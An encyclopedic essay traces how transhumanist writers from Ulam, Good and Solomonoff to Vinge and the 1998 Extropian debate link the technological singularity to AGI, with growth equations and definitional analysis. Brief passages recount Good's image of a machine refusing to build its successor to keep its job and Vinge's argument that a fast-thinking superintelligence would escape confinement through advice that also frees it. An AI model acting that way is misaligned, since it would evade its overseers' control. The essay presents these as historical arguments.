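# The technological singularity and artificial general intelligence in transhumanist thought

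## The claim and its terms

The technological singularity is a supposed future point or period at which technology transforms human life beyond recognition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can; the term in older texts is "human-level AI". Transhumanism is the movement that holds that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Its writers have long discussed the singularity and AGI together, and often treat the creation of AGI as the singularity itself or as its trigger. Anyone who accepts either view can read a forecast of AGI as a forecast of the singularity.

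*The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) equates the singularity with the arrival of AGI more bluntly than most texts do. It lists what "singularity" refers to in different fields: infinity in mathematics, black holes in physics, the big bang in cosmology, and "in technology the advent of the AGI". Lara, Lizcano and colleagues then weaken this claim by calling AGI a necessary condition for the singularity and adding two others, that the AGI must be replicable and that it must become publicly visible. They regard both as practically settled, since John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself, and a secret of this size would leak. That leaves AGI as the main condition still to be met, but a necessary condition for the singularity is not the same as the singularity itself.

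The slip affects their main result, a probability. Lara and colleagues take nine abilities, among them learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems, and seven achievements of AI, such as Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. They assign probabilities by judgement and update them with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. An ability for which they find no evidence stays at 50%. The average over the nine abilities is 83%. They label this figure the probability of the singularity in their table of results but the probability of AGI in their conclusions, which is consistent only if the two are the same thing. The figure is also a weak forecast of AGI. Three of the nine abilities end at 50% or 60%, and a system without initiative is hardly general. If AGI needs all nine abilities, and they are independent of one another,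 its probability is the product of the same values, about 14%.

Singularitarianism is the belief that a singularity is likely and that people should act to make it go well. A current encyclopedia definition of the term describes the singularity as the creation of superintelligence, meaning an intellect of any construction that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) reports that writers on the subject often expect acceleration to end in a singularity "related to" the emergence of superintelligence, but he doesn't specify how the two are related. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the literature often uses AGI, superintelligence and the older word "ultraintelligence" interchangeably, which causes confusion.

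### What the words mean

Definitions of AGI generally require a broad system but differ on how capable it must be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the bar at roughly the intelligence of the median human. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can do. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) requires the full range of human problem solving, though the machine may use its own methods. These standards differ substantially because some humans can prove a new theorem or design a jet engine, but the median human cannot. A machine that could do whatever any human can do would combine the skills of thousands of specialists, which no person has ever done, and would already be some way towards superintelligence. The distance between AGI and superintelligence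 therefore depends partly on how AGI is defined.

Superintelligence has to be general too. Chess programs have beaten world champions since 1997, but nobody calls them superintelligent in the full sense. *AI as IA* (2025) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences to cover such cases. Bostrom's definition also leaves open whether a superintelligence runs on a computer or an altered brain. AGI is artificial by definition, so the two terms differ in the kinds of systems they cover as well as in the level of ability they require.

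A machine equal to one competent engineer could read a specification, write and test a design, find the fault when the design fails, and learn another line of work about as well as the engineer could. It would be AGI on the median-human definition. A company that switched it on would gain one engineer, which would hardly change the pace of a field where ten thousand people already work. A machine would be superintelligent if it were better than every research team in the world at choosing and solving problems, and had the same lead in practically every other field. Its arrival would immediately change what people could expect from a year of research.

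The engineer-machine's one advantage over a human engineer is that its owners can copy it. Ten thousand copies would double the workforce of the field. Whether ten thousand competent engineers would do better work together than the best team depends on how research works, so it can't be settled by defining AGI.

An intelligence explosion is one proposed route from the first machine to the second. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965 for the runaway process that follows if machines can design better machines, which design better ones still. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as a series in which AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on. The definition in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also requires each round to be faster and better than the last. Recent authors call the mechanism recursive self-improvement,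 and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves that name for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve. A "seed AI", which can improve its own design, would qualify, but a chess program that gets stronger by playing itself would not, because it gets no better at building chess programs.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the hypothesized end state. AGI is not part of this sequence.

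Definitions also differ on how extreme the end state must be. In mathematics, growth has a finite-time singularity when it reaches infinity at a definite date. Exponential growth never does this. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty, but it is always finite. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three), infinitely many doublings fit into two years. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses "singularity" in this strict sense, as infinite progress in finite time. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which produces no singularity in the mathematical sense. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a "weak"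 singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time.

Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence through biology, drugs or links to computers, as an alternative to building AI. Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means copying a human mind from a brain to a computer. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) lists brain emulation and biological enhancement among the possible paths to superintelligence that do not depend on ever faster processors. He also observes that those who stress the singularity's benefits and those who stress its risks both sympathise with the transhumanist hope that humans will survive in another physical form, for instance as uploads.

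An uploaded human mind may or may not count as AGI. It runs on a computer and can do what a human can do, as an AGI would, but nobody designed its intelligence. Someone who defines the singularity as the creation of AGI therefore has to decide whether a world transformed by uploads would count. This matters to transhumanists because their movement is about changing human beings, and a definition that mentions only AGI may leave out those changes.

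### Definition, cause or date

"The singularity is the creation of AGI" can be a definition, a claim about what causes the singularity, or a claim about when it happens. Writers seldom say which they mean, and different facts would refute each. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) notes part of this ambiguity, saying that advanced AI has often been treated as the singularity's primary driver and in some cases as the basis of its definition.

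Taken as a definition, the sentence means that the two expressions refer to the same event, as "bachelor" and "unmarried man" refer to the same people. This can be tested by asking whether a singularity without AGI is a contradiction, not by measurement. Suppose that geneticists and surgeons make a few thousand researchers far more intelligent than any human so far, that these researchers end most disease and rebuild industry within five years, and that nobody ever builds AGI. The story may be unlikely, but it is hard to find a contradiction in it. It also satisfies the definition that Erden himself adopts, which does not mention AI and describes a singularity as a period in which major breakthroughs come within extremely short times and together change the human condition, on a timescale that matters to an individual life.

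Other authors do include a machine in their definition of the singularity, but it is seldom just AGI. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* defines the singularity as the point at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. The engineer-machine would be AGI without a singularity if it turned out to be no good at redesigning itself. So neither AGI nor the singularity implies the other, at least under these definitions.

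A writer can stipulate that "singularity" means the creation of AGI, and a stipulation cannot be false. But the word then no longer implies upheaval, so the claim that AGI will transform human life beyond recognition needs its own evidence. A writer who defines the word this way may still be tempted to draw on its older associations, such as runaway change and the end of prediction.

Read as a causal claim, the sentence means that AGI will bring about a separate event. In Müller's account of the usual steps, AI research first produces systems of human-level intelligence. Because these systems are as able as their makers, they can develop AI that surpasses the human level. The superintelligent systems quickly improve themselves or build more intelligent successors, and from then on the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict. He calls the sharp turn after superintelligence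 arrives the "singularity", which places it two steps after AGI. A weaker form of the same idea is now common outside transhumanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes that people often use "AGI" to imply that something important happens at roughly human level, and that this assumption drives some of the current heavy investment in AI.

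The causal claim would be weakened if AGI arrived without upheaval, that is, if companies ran the engineer-machine in large numbers and research, the economy and daily life kept changing at about their old pace. How much it would be weakened depends on how strongly the claim is stated. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* says that superintelligence could emerge *if* AGI undergoes recursive self-improvement. Under that condition AGI is not enough by itself, so a decade without upheaval after its arrival would not refute the claim. A testable version would need to include the assertion that AGI is sufficient, the conditions under which it is, and a time limit for the upheaval to follow.

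The opposite case, upheaval without AGI, is a problem only for those who hold that AGI is the *necessary* cause, but they are a sizeable group and the case is not far-fetched. Building better AI takes skill at AI research, but not obviously at law or medicine. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives small examples of partial automation in which people have already used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, to help write the code of new AI systems, and to run experiments that improve them. A system that did all of this well and little else would not be AGI, but it might still start an intelligence explosion, if one is possible. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports that AI researchers remain divided on whether it is.

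The claim about dates is the most practical of the three, and probably the one people most often act on. It holds that the singularity, however defined and whatever its cause, will come so soon after AGI that one date serves for both. AGI need not cause the singularity for this to be true, since cheap computing might produce both independently in the same year. In practice, though, the claim nearly always rests on a belief about takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. The two dates roughly coincide if takeoff is "hard" and lasts days or weeks, but not if it is "soft" and lasts years or decades.

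A long delay would refute the claim even if AGI did cause the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, a gap of sixteen years. Treating the first date as his forecast for the singularity would misreport him.

The length of the delay between AGI and the singularity also depends on how each writer defines the two. If AGI means matching the median human, it arrives earlier, and the delay is longer, than if it means doing everything any human can do, even when the course of events is the same. The "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds the human level, follows AGI almost at once under the more demanding definition, while the "strong" one may never follow. A forecast that AGI and the singularity will coincide can be proved wrong only if its author fixes both thresholds before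 either event occurs.

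## From von Neumann to Vinge, 1958 to 1993

The word "singularity" was first used in this subject in discussions of accelerating change, the idea that technology alters human life faster and faster. The idea of an intelligence explosion came from an argument about machines that design better machines. The two ideas developed largely separately until the 1980s, when Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined them under the name "singularity".

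### Accelerating change

People extrapolated technological progress to infinity before electronic computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. He later extended the law to human thought, but he was not writing about thinking machines. In 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

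The word "singularity" came half a century later. John von Neumann died in February 1957, and his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote his obituary for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about ever faster technological progress and how it was changing the way people live. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

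That sentence is all Ulam reports of the conversation. It comes in a paragraph about the value people place on mathematics, right after von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its curiosity about science, and Ulam then moves on to his friend's sense of humour. He gives no date, uses no quotation marks and does not say which of the two men chose the word. Ulam (1957) warned the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that his draft was hasty and uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes. Later writers may well be right to credit von Neumann with the phrase, but they are quoting Ulam's wording.

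Both men knew "essential singularity" as a term from complex analysis, where it means a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so that it neither settles on one value nor simply goes to infinity. On the next page Ulam borrows another term from the same field, writing that von Neumann's great knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Such an extension cannot pass through a singularity. Ulam does not spell out the connection, but if he had this in mind, the singularity was a point where extrapolation from the past fails, not a date at which some quantity becomes infinite.

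Ulam describes von Neumann's work on computing, his interest in the nervous system and his unfinished theory of automata, but does not connect any of them, or machine minds, with the singularity. He also mentions that von Neumann expected an almost immediate calamity after the Second World War. Ulam's sentence about the singularity does not rule out a war as the break in human affairs.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

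Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and finds the idea of an intelligence explosion, though not the term, in a paper I. J. Good wrote in 1959.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would probably cost many times more, but a baby Newton, or something better, would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate this machine, explain its own design to it and ask it for a larger and much cheaper successor. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow,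 with progress far faster than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

In 1962, Good included a biological fallback in his account of the explosion. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he thought the main hope of explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women, who might then find a way through it. He considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. The famous passage he published three years later mentions only machines.

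The argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
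5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Such a machine could plausibly design something better than itself, because people designed it and it is a better designer than they are. But Good compares the machine with any one person, and a large team would probably have spent years building it. The claim that an explosion would follow has less support. It requires each generation to find further improvements without running into growing difficulty, and in this passage Good says the explosion would "unquestionably" happen but gives no argument for it.

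Good's five steps start from a machine far above the human level, so they are not an argument about AGI. He discusses human-level machines only in his answer to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he linked AGI to superintelligence with a guess about cost, writing that it was "fairly probable" that, if engineers could build a human-level machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

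Good took the condition about docility seriously but didn't say how to meet it. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, yet he allows that the machine's value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant. He estimates that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggests that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". The condition is easily lost when the sentence is quoted. For example, *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on organism.earth ends the sentence with a full stop just before the condition.

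Good also considered a plot he knew from science fiction, in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He wrote that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The intelligence explosion would then need only one machine that keeps changing, which is close to what later writers call a seed AI.

Good concluded that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. Until such a machine existed, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in very close partnership, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the human supplying imagination. He thought the successes of such partnerships would probably attract large grants for further work by about 1980. Good treated the partnership as a stage on the way to the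 machine, while Vinge would later treat it as a way to reach superhuman intelligence without one.

### Two laws of growth

Good does not say how fast intelligence would grow in an explosion, so his argument leaves open whether there would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Let x be the level of capability, on whatever scale one chooses, and t the time in years. Suppose first that capability grows in proportion to its present level:

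dx/dt = kx, with the solution x(t) = x₀e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting level and k is a constant. This is exponential growth, so each doubling takes (ln 2)/k years whatever the level, and x is finite at every date.

Now suppose that more capable machines are also better at making improvements, so that the percentage growth rate rises in step with x. The level then enters the equation twice:

dx/dt = kx², with the solution x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

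Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, so x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), and x grows without limit as that date approaches. Doubling from any level x takes 1/(2kx) years, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

With x₀ = 1 and k = 1/4, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, which add up to 4 years. The table compares this with a constant doubling time of two years:

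| Years elapsed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value |

After two years both quantities have exactly doubled, so a record that covers only one doubling is little help in telling the two laws apart. Any power of x above one, not just the square, leads to infinity at a finite date, although that date may be very distant if the power is only slightly above one. Steady doubling never reaches infinity at a finite date, so the doubling of coal output could not by itself have given Adams his line to infinity.

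### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher known for his mathematical theory of inductive inference, derived a finite date of this kind for AI. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) sets out milestones that include a general theory of problem solving, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and a machine with near-human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. The later milestones are a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community and one with many times that capacity. Solomonoff was unsure about the early part of the schedule, and allowed anything from 1 to 50 years for the general theory alone.

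His equations start from the human computer scientists alone, at the point when machines of about human ability become cheap enough to buy in large numbers. Let c be the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let p be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on new machines. Then

dc/dt = Rp

d(ln p)/dt = Ac

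The first equation means that money buys additional artificial researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff sets A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would double p every four years, roughly the rate he saw around him. Differentiating the first equation, substituting the second and integrating gives

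dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term produces the second law of growth, and for any positive R the community becomes infinite at a finite date. R = 1 means spending enough in a year, at the starting price, to match the entire human community. Solomonoff gives the time to infinity as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Exact integration gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long.

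He then estimated dates. In 1985 he put the hardware equivalent of a human brain at ten million dollars, so ten thousand would cost 100 billion dollars. At the existing rate of progress, that cost would fall to 100 million dollars in forty years. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, so the "infinity point" would come about 11 years later, around 2036. This assumes that someone has also solved the software problem by 2025.

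Most of the growth in this model comes at the end. With R = 0.1, the community takes a little over five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold. After one more year, it is a hundred times its original size and about six weeks from the infinity point.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling. Past falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only faith that more would be discovered. He settled for a hundredfold growth in 11 years, which would still be an upheaval. He asked his readers to imagine everything the previous century had produced, including relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers,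 arriving in one year.

The model brings the two older ideas close together, because machine minds drive the acceleration. It does not need full AGI, since the machines have to match people only in the fields they were designed for. The equations describe growth in the number of researchers at about the human level, so no single machine has to be more intelligent than a person, and ten thousand copies of one competent engineer-machine would be enough. In an afterthought, Solomonoff argued that one large machine would be far more productive than the same capacity divided among separate scientists, because its parts could share everything they had, while people have to talk to each other. That extra productivity would make the runaway even faster.

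### Vinge's word

Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes both the interview and the *Omni* piece, and has no earlier example of the word in this sense.

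In *Omni* in 1983, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His better-known 1993 paper contains neither the black-hole comparison nor the term "event horizon".

Vinge's 1983 wording is also more exact than some later versions. The known laws of physics can still describe what happens at a black hole's event horizon, the boundary from which light cannot escape, but they fail at the centre. The Long Now Foundation, which credits the metaphor to Vinge, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking on how the laws of science and the ability to predict break down there. Vinge's comparison concerns this failure, and he did not claim that anything in human affairs would become infinite. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived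 by Elon University, he said he chose the word "singularity" because things beyond that point are "completely unknowable".

Vinge first encountered the problem as a novelist, because a writer cannot extrapolate realistically to an interstellar civilisation if minds greater than ours are coming soon. He wrote in *Omni* that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

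According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge wrote in 1983 that the means by which greater intelligence would arise "cannot yet be predicted" and were "not important". He did have machines in mind, however. In the 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled reasoning that if people ever got a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different, because the creative impulse would no longer come from us. This reasoning comes close to treating AGI as the trigger for the singularity.

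Some of Vinge's readers adopted the word but left out the idea of minds greater than ours. The same dictionary quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which a character credits the idea of the singularity to Vinge (printed as "Vernor and Vinge") and explains it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. This describes accelerating change, much as Ulam's sentence does.

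### The paper of 1993

Later writers usually cite *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk Vinge gave in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In it, he predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. A slightly revised version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), appeared in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, and Max More and Natasha Vita-More included the essay in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013).

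Vinge lists four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers may "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology may find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

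Vinge discusses AGI only in a remark on the first of these. He says that most of the controversy about AI concerns whether people can create human equivalence in a machine. If they can, he sees "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. Like Good's remark about double the cost, this is an assertion, which Vinge does not argue for at any length.

Vinge sees another reason for confidence in the fact that the event could happen in any of four ways. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the routes can fail independently, and by his own account three of them depend largely on better computer hardware. A long stall in hardware would hold back all three and leave only the biological route.

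Vinge based his forecast mostly on the hardware trend. A fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This range is the better test of his forecast, because the looser "within thirty years" ended in 2023.

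Vinge expects a break, and not merely faster progress, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems mostly at the speed of natural selection, which has to test each solution in the world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster than we do would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. They could also create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale".

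That phrase describes the second law of growth, in which each step takes less time than the last. But a few lines later Vinge calls the same change "an exponential runaway", which describes the first law. He was a mathematician and knew the difference, but his argument did not depend on it. In this paper too, the singularity is the point at which people must throw away their old models, and growth under either law could bring that about if it were fast enough.

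### Why progress alone would level off

Vinge came across Ulam's sentence while looking for precursors, but did not think it expressed his own idea. He noted that von Neumann had even used the word "singularity" but seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", not superhuman minds. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", Vinge wrote. In 2001 he repeated that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing". Both men expected the situation to become unknowable, but for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than a human.

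Vinge expected that without greater minds there would be a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this picture from the biologist Gunther Stent, whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) predicts an end of progress. One limit Stent describes is people's ability to use what they have. Vinge adds a limit on the supply side. Each generation of hardware is more complex to design than the last, but human designers do not become more intelligent. If people never automate more of the design work, hardware performance levels off, which Vinge thought would become visible in the early 2000s. The result would probably look like a golden age, with some very powerful hardware, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge points out that Stent himself had named transhuman intelligence as a development sufficient to overturn his projections.

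In Ulam's sentence, acceleration itself leads to the singularity, whereas for Vinge it does so only if it produces a greater-than-human intelligence before the limits of human designers stop it.

The weak point in Vinge's argument is the inference that, because people cannot do the design work unaided, only superhuman intelligence can keep progress going. Vinge says that programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design were already taking over routine work in 1993, and none of them was superhuman. Solomonoff's equations also produce runaway progress from researchers at about the human level, if there are enough of them. Vinge could answer that a well-connected group of such researchers is itself a superhuman entity, since he accepts that networks could become superhumanly intelligent. But that would make his requirement of superhuman intelligence much easier to meet.

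Vinge did not treat the Singularity as certain. At a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, a minority of participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware might be short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if they were right, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were right, "we might never see a Singularity". Hardware kept improving after the early 2000s, so the warning sign he named did not appear, which removes one reason for doubt but does not address the philosophical ones.

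Fisher and Severini present Vinge as the founder of the view that a radical transformation is inevitable. They find three mechanisms in the 1993 paper: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion, and the competitive advantage that drives people to build such systems first. The third was new, and Vinge does argue that laws against the technology would only ensure that someone else gets it first. But his claim is conditional, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and he takes seriously the possibility that it can't, describing the world that would follow.

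### Superhuman minds with and without AI

Vinge accepted Good's idea of a runaway but rejected the condition Good attached to it. An ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He thought physical confinement would fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would have years of his own time to devise helpful advice that would also set him free. He thought rules built into the machine's mind would also fail, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals.

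The fast prisoner illustrates what Vinge calls "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at a higher speed. "Strong superhumanity" would involve a better kind of mind. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight. He thinks the best guesses about life after the singularity would come from considering the strong form. An AGI at the level of the median human, on faster hardware, would be superhuman only in the weak sense.

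Vinge gave much of the paper to intelligence amplification because people who speak of creating superhuman minds "are usually imagining an AI project". He thought amplification was very likely the easier route, since evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top mark in any written intelligence test. He proposed mixed teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, displays that let human intuition guide a machine's search for solutions, and direct links to the brain, where even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus. In the NASA version, he added that the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might bring about the singularity "before anything else", but he left that remark out of the revised version.

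Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove safer than building artificial intelligence, but admitted that he could not show it. Enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" and would carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness. A creature built from nothing might be kinder than one descended from predators. He therefore preferred neither approach on grounds of safety, and wanted research to keep both open.

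Vinge's definition of the singularity requires superhuman intelligence, and AI is one of four ways to reach it. Superhuman minds produced through biology or networks would therefore bring about a singularity without AGI. Machines of human ability would not amount to one if nothing more intelligent followed. Vinge also believed that a human-equivalent machine would soon lead to a superhuman one, but that prediction could be false without affecting his definition.

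Later usage often keeps that causal claim and drops the other three routes. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as names for the same chain of events, from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction now defines the singularity as a radical transformation of society by technology, especially the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence. The first quotation it lists under that definition, the passage from *Omni*, does not mention computers.

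## The transhumanists' debate of 1998

Good and Vinge had both asserted, with little argument, that human-level machines would soon lead to superhuman ones. In September 1998 a group of transhumanists, scientists and science fiction writers examined this claim along with the rest of Vinge's idea, and some rejected it.

Much of the debate took place on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist circle that had formed in California around 1990. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and Extropians as people who seek to increase it. Its author, Max More, was president of the Extropy Institute, and later wrote in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that most of current transhumanism grew out of the circle. More was an insider, but the participants did include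 Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a programmer who wanted to build a seed AI.

The economist Robin Hanson organised the debate. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complains that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one point. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September. I. J. Good and Gunther Stent were invited, but neither wrote a comment. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints eight of the thirteen comments, but not Yudkowsky's.

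### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, agreed with much of what Vinge had written and, like him, thought the singularity likely but not certain. He complained, however, that the word had at least three meanings, sometimes in the work of a single author. The reprint in *The Transhumanist Reader* gives them in this order:

- Verticality: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
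- Superintelligence: "The creation of superhuman artificial intelligence".
- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe that technology would accelerate enormously, that a superhuman AI would appear, and that people could not foresee what would follow, but Bostrom could not tell which of these claims belonged to the definition of the singularity. If the first two came true but people could still foresee much of what followed, either there was no singularity, or there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another.

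None of the three claims is about the creation of AGI. The superintelligence claim comes closest, but superintelligence requires more than human ability. The claim's wording is also narrower than Vinge's condition, which superhuman minds produced by biology or networks would meet. Bostrom did not use the word "artificial" strictly, since later in the same comment he allowed that the first, weak superintelligences might be uploads.

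He then compared superintelligence with nanotechnology, by which he meant mature molecular manufacturing with a nearly general assembler, a machine able to build almost anything from its molecular parts. He believed either technology would fairly soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology should make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a human brain. Researchers could then either develop AI software for that hardware, probably with neural networks and genetic algorithms, or upload outstanding human brains and run them at high speed. He suspected the software might take as little as a few years. If the software proved very hard to develop and uploading proved impossible, the singularity would be delayed.

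Bostrom did not think nanotechnology alone would bring a singularity. He expected progress to be very fast by the standards of 1998, but designing complex machines and medical instruments would be hugely difficult, and it would presumably take several years before nanotechnology made most things. Superintelligence, he thought, might bring a singularity even without nanotechnology. Important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include thought and experience, though nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

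Bostrom withheld the word "singularity" in the case where change would take years and allowed it in the case where change could be very quick. In practice, his criterion was Verticality, and superintelligence mattered because it could make change fast enough. He did not say this himself, and he left open whether a superintelligence that changed the world slowly would count as a singularity.

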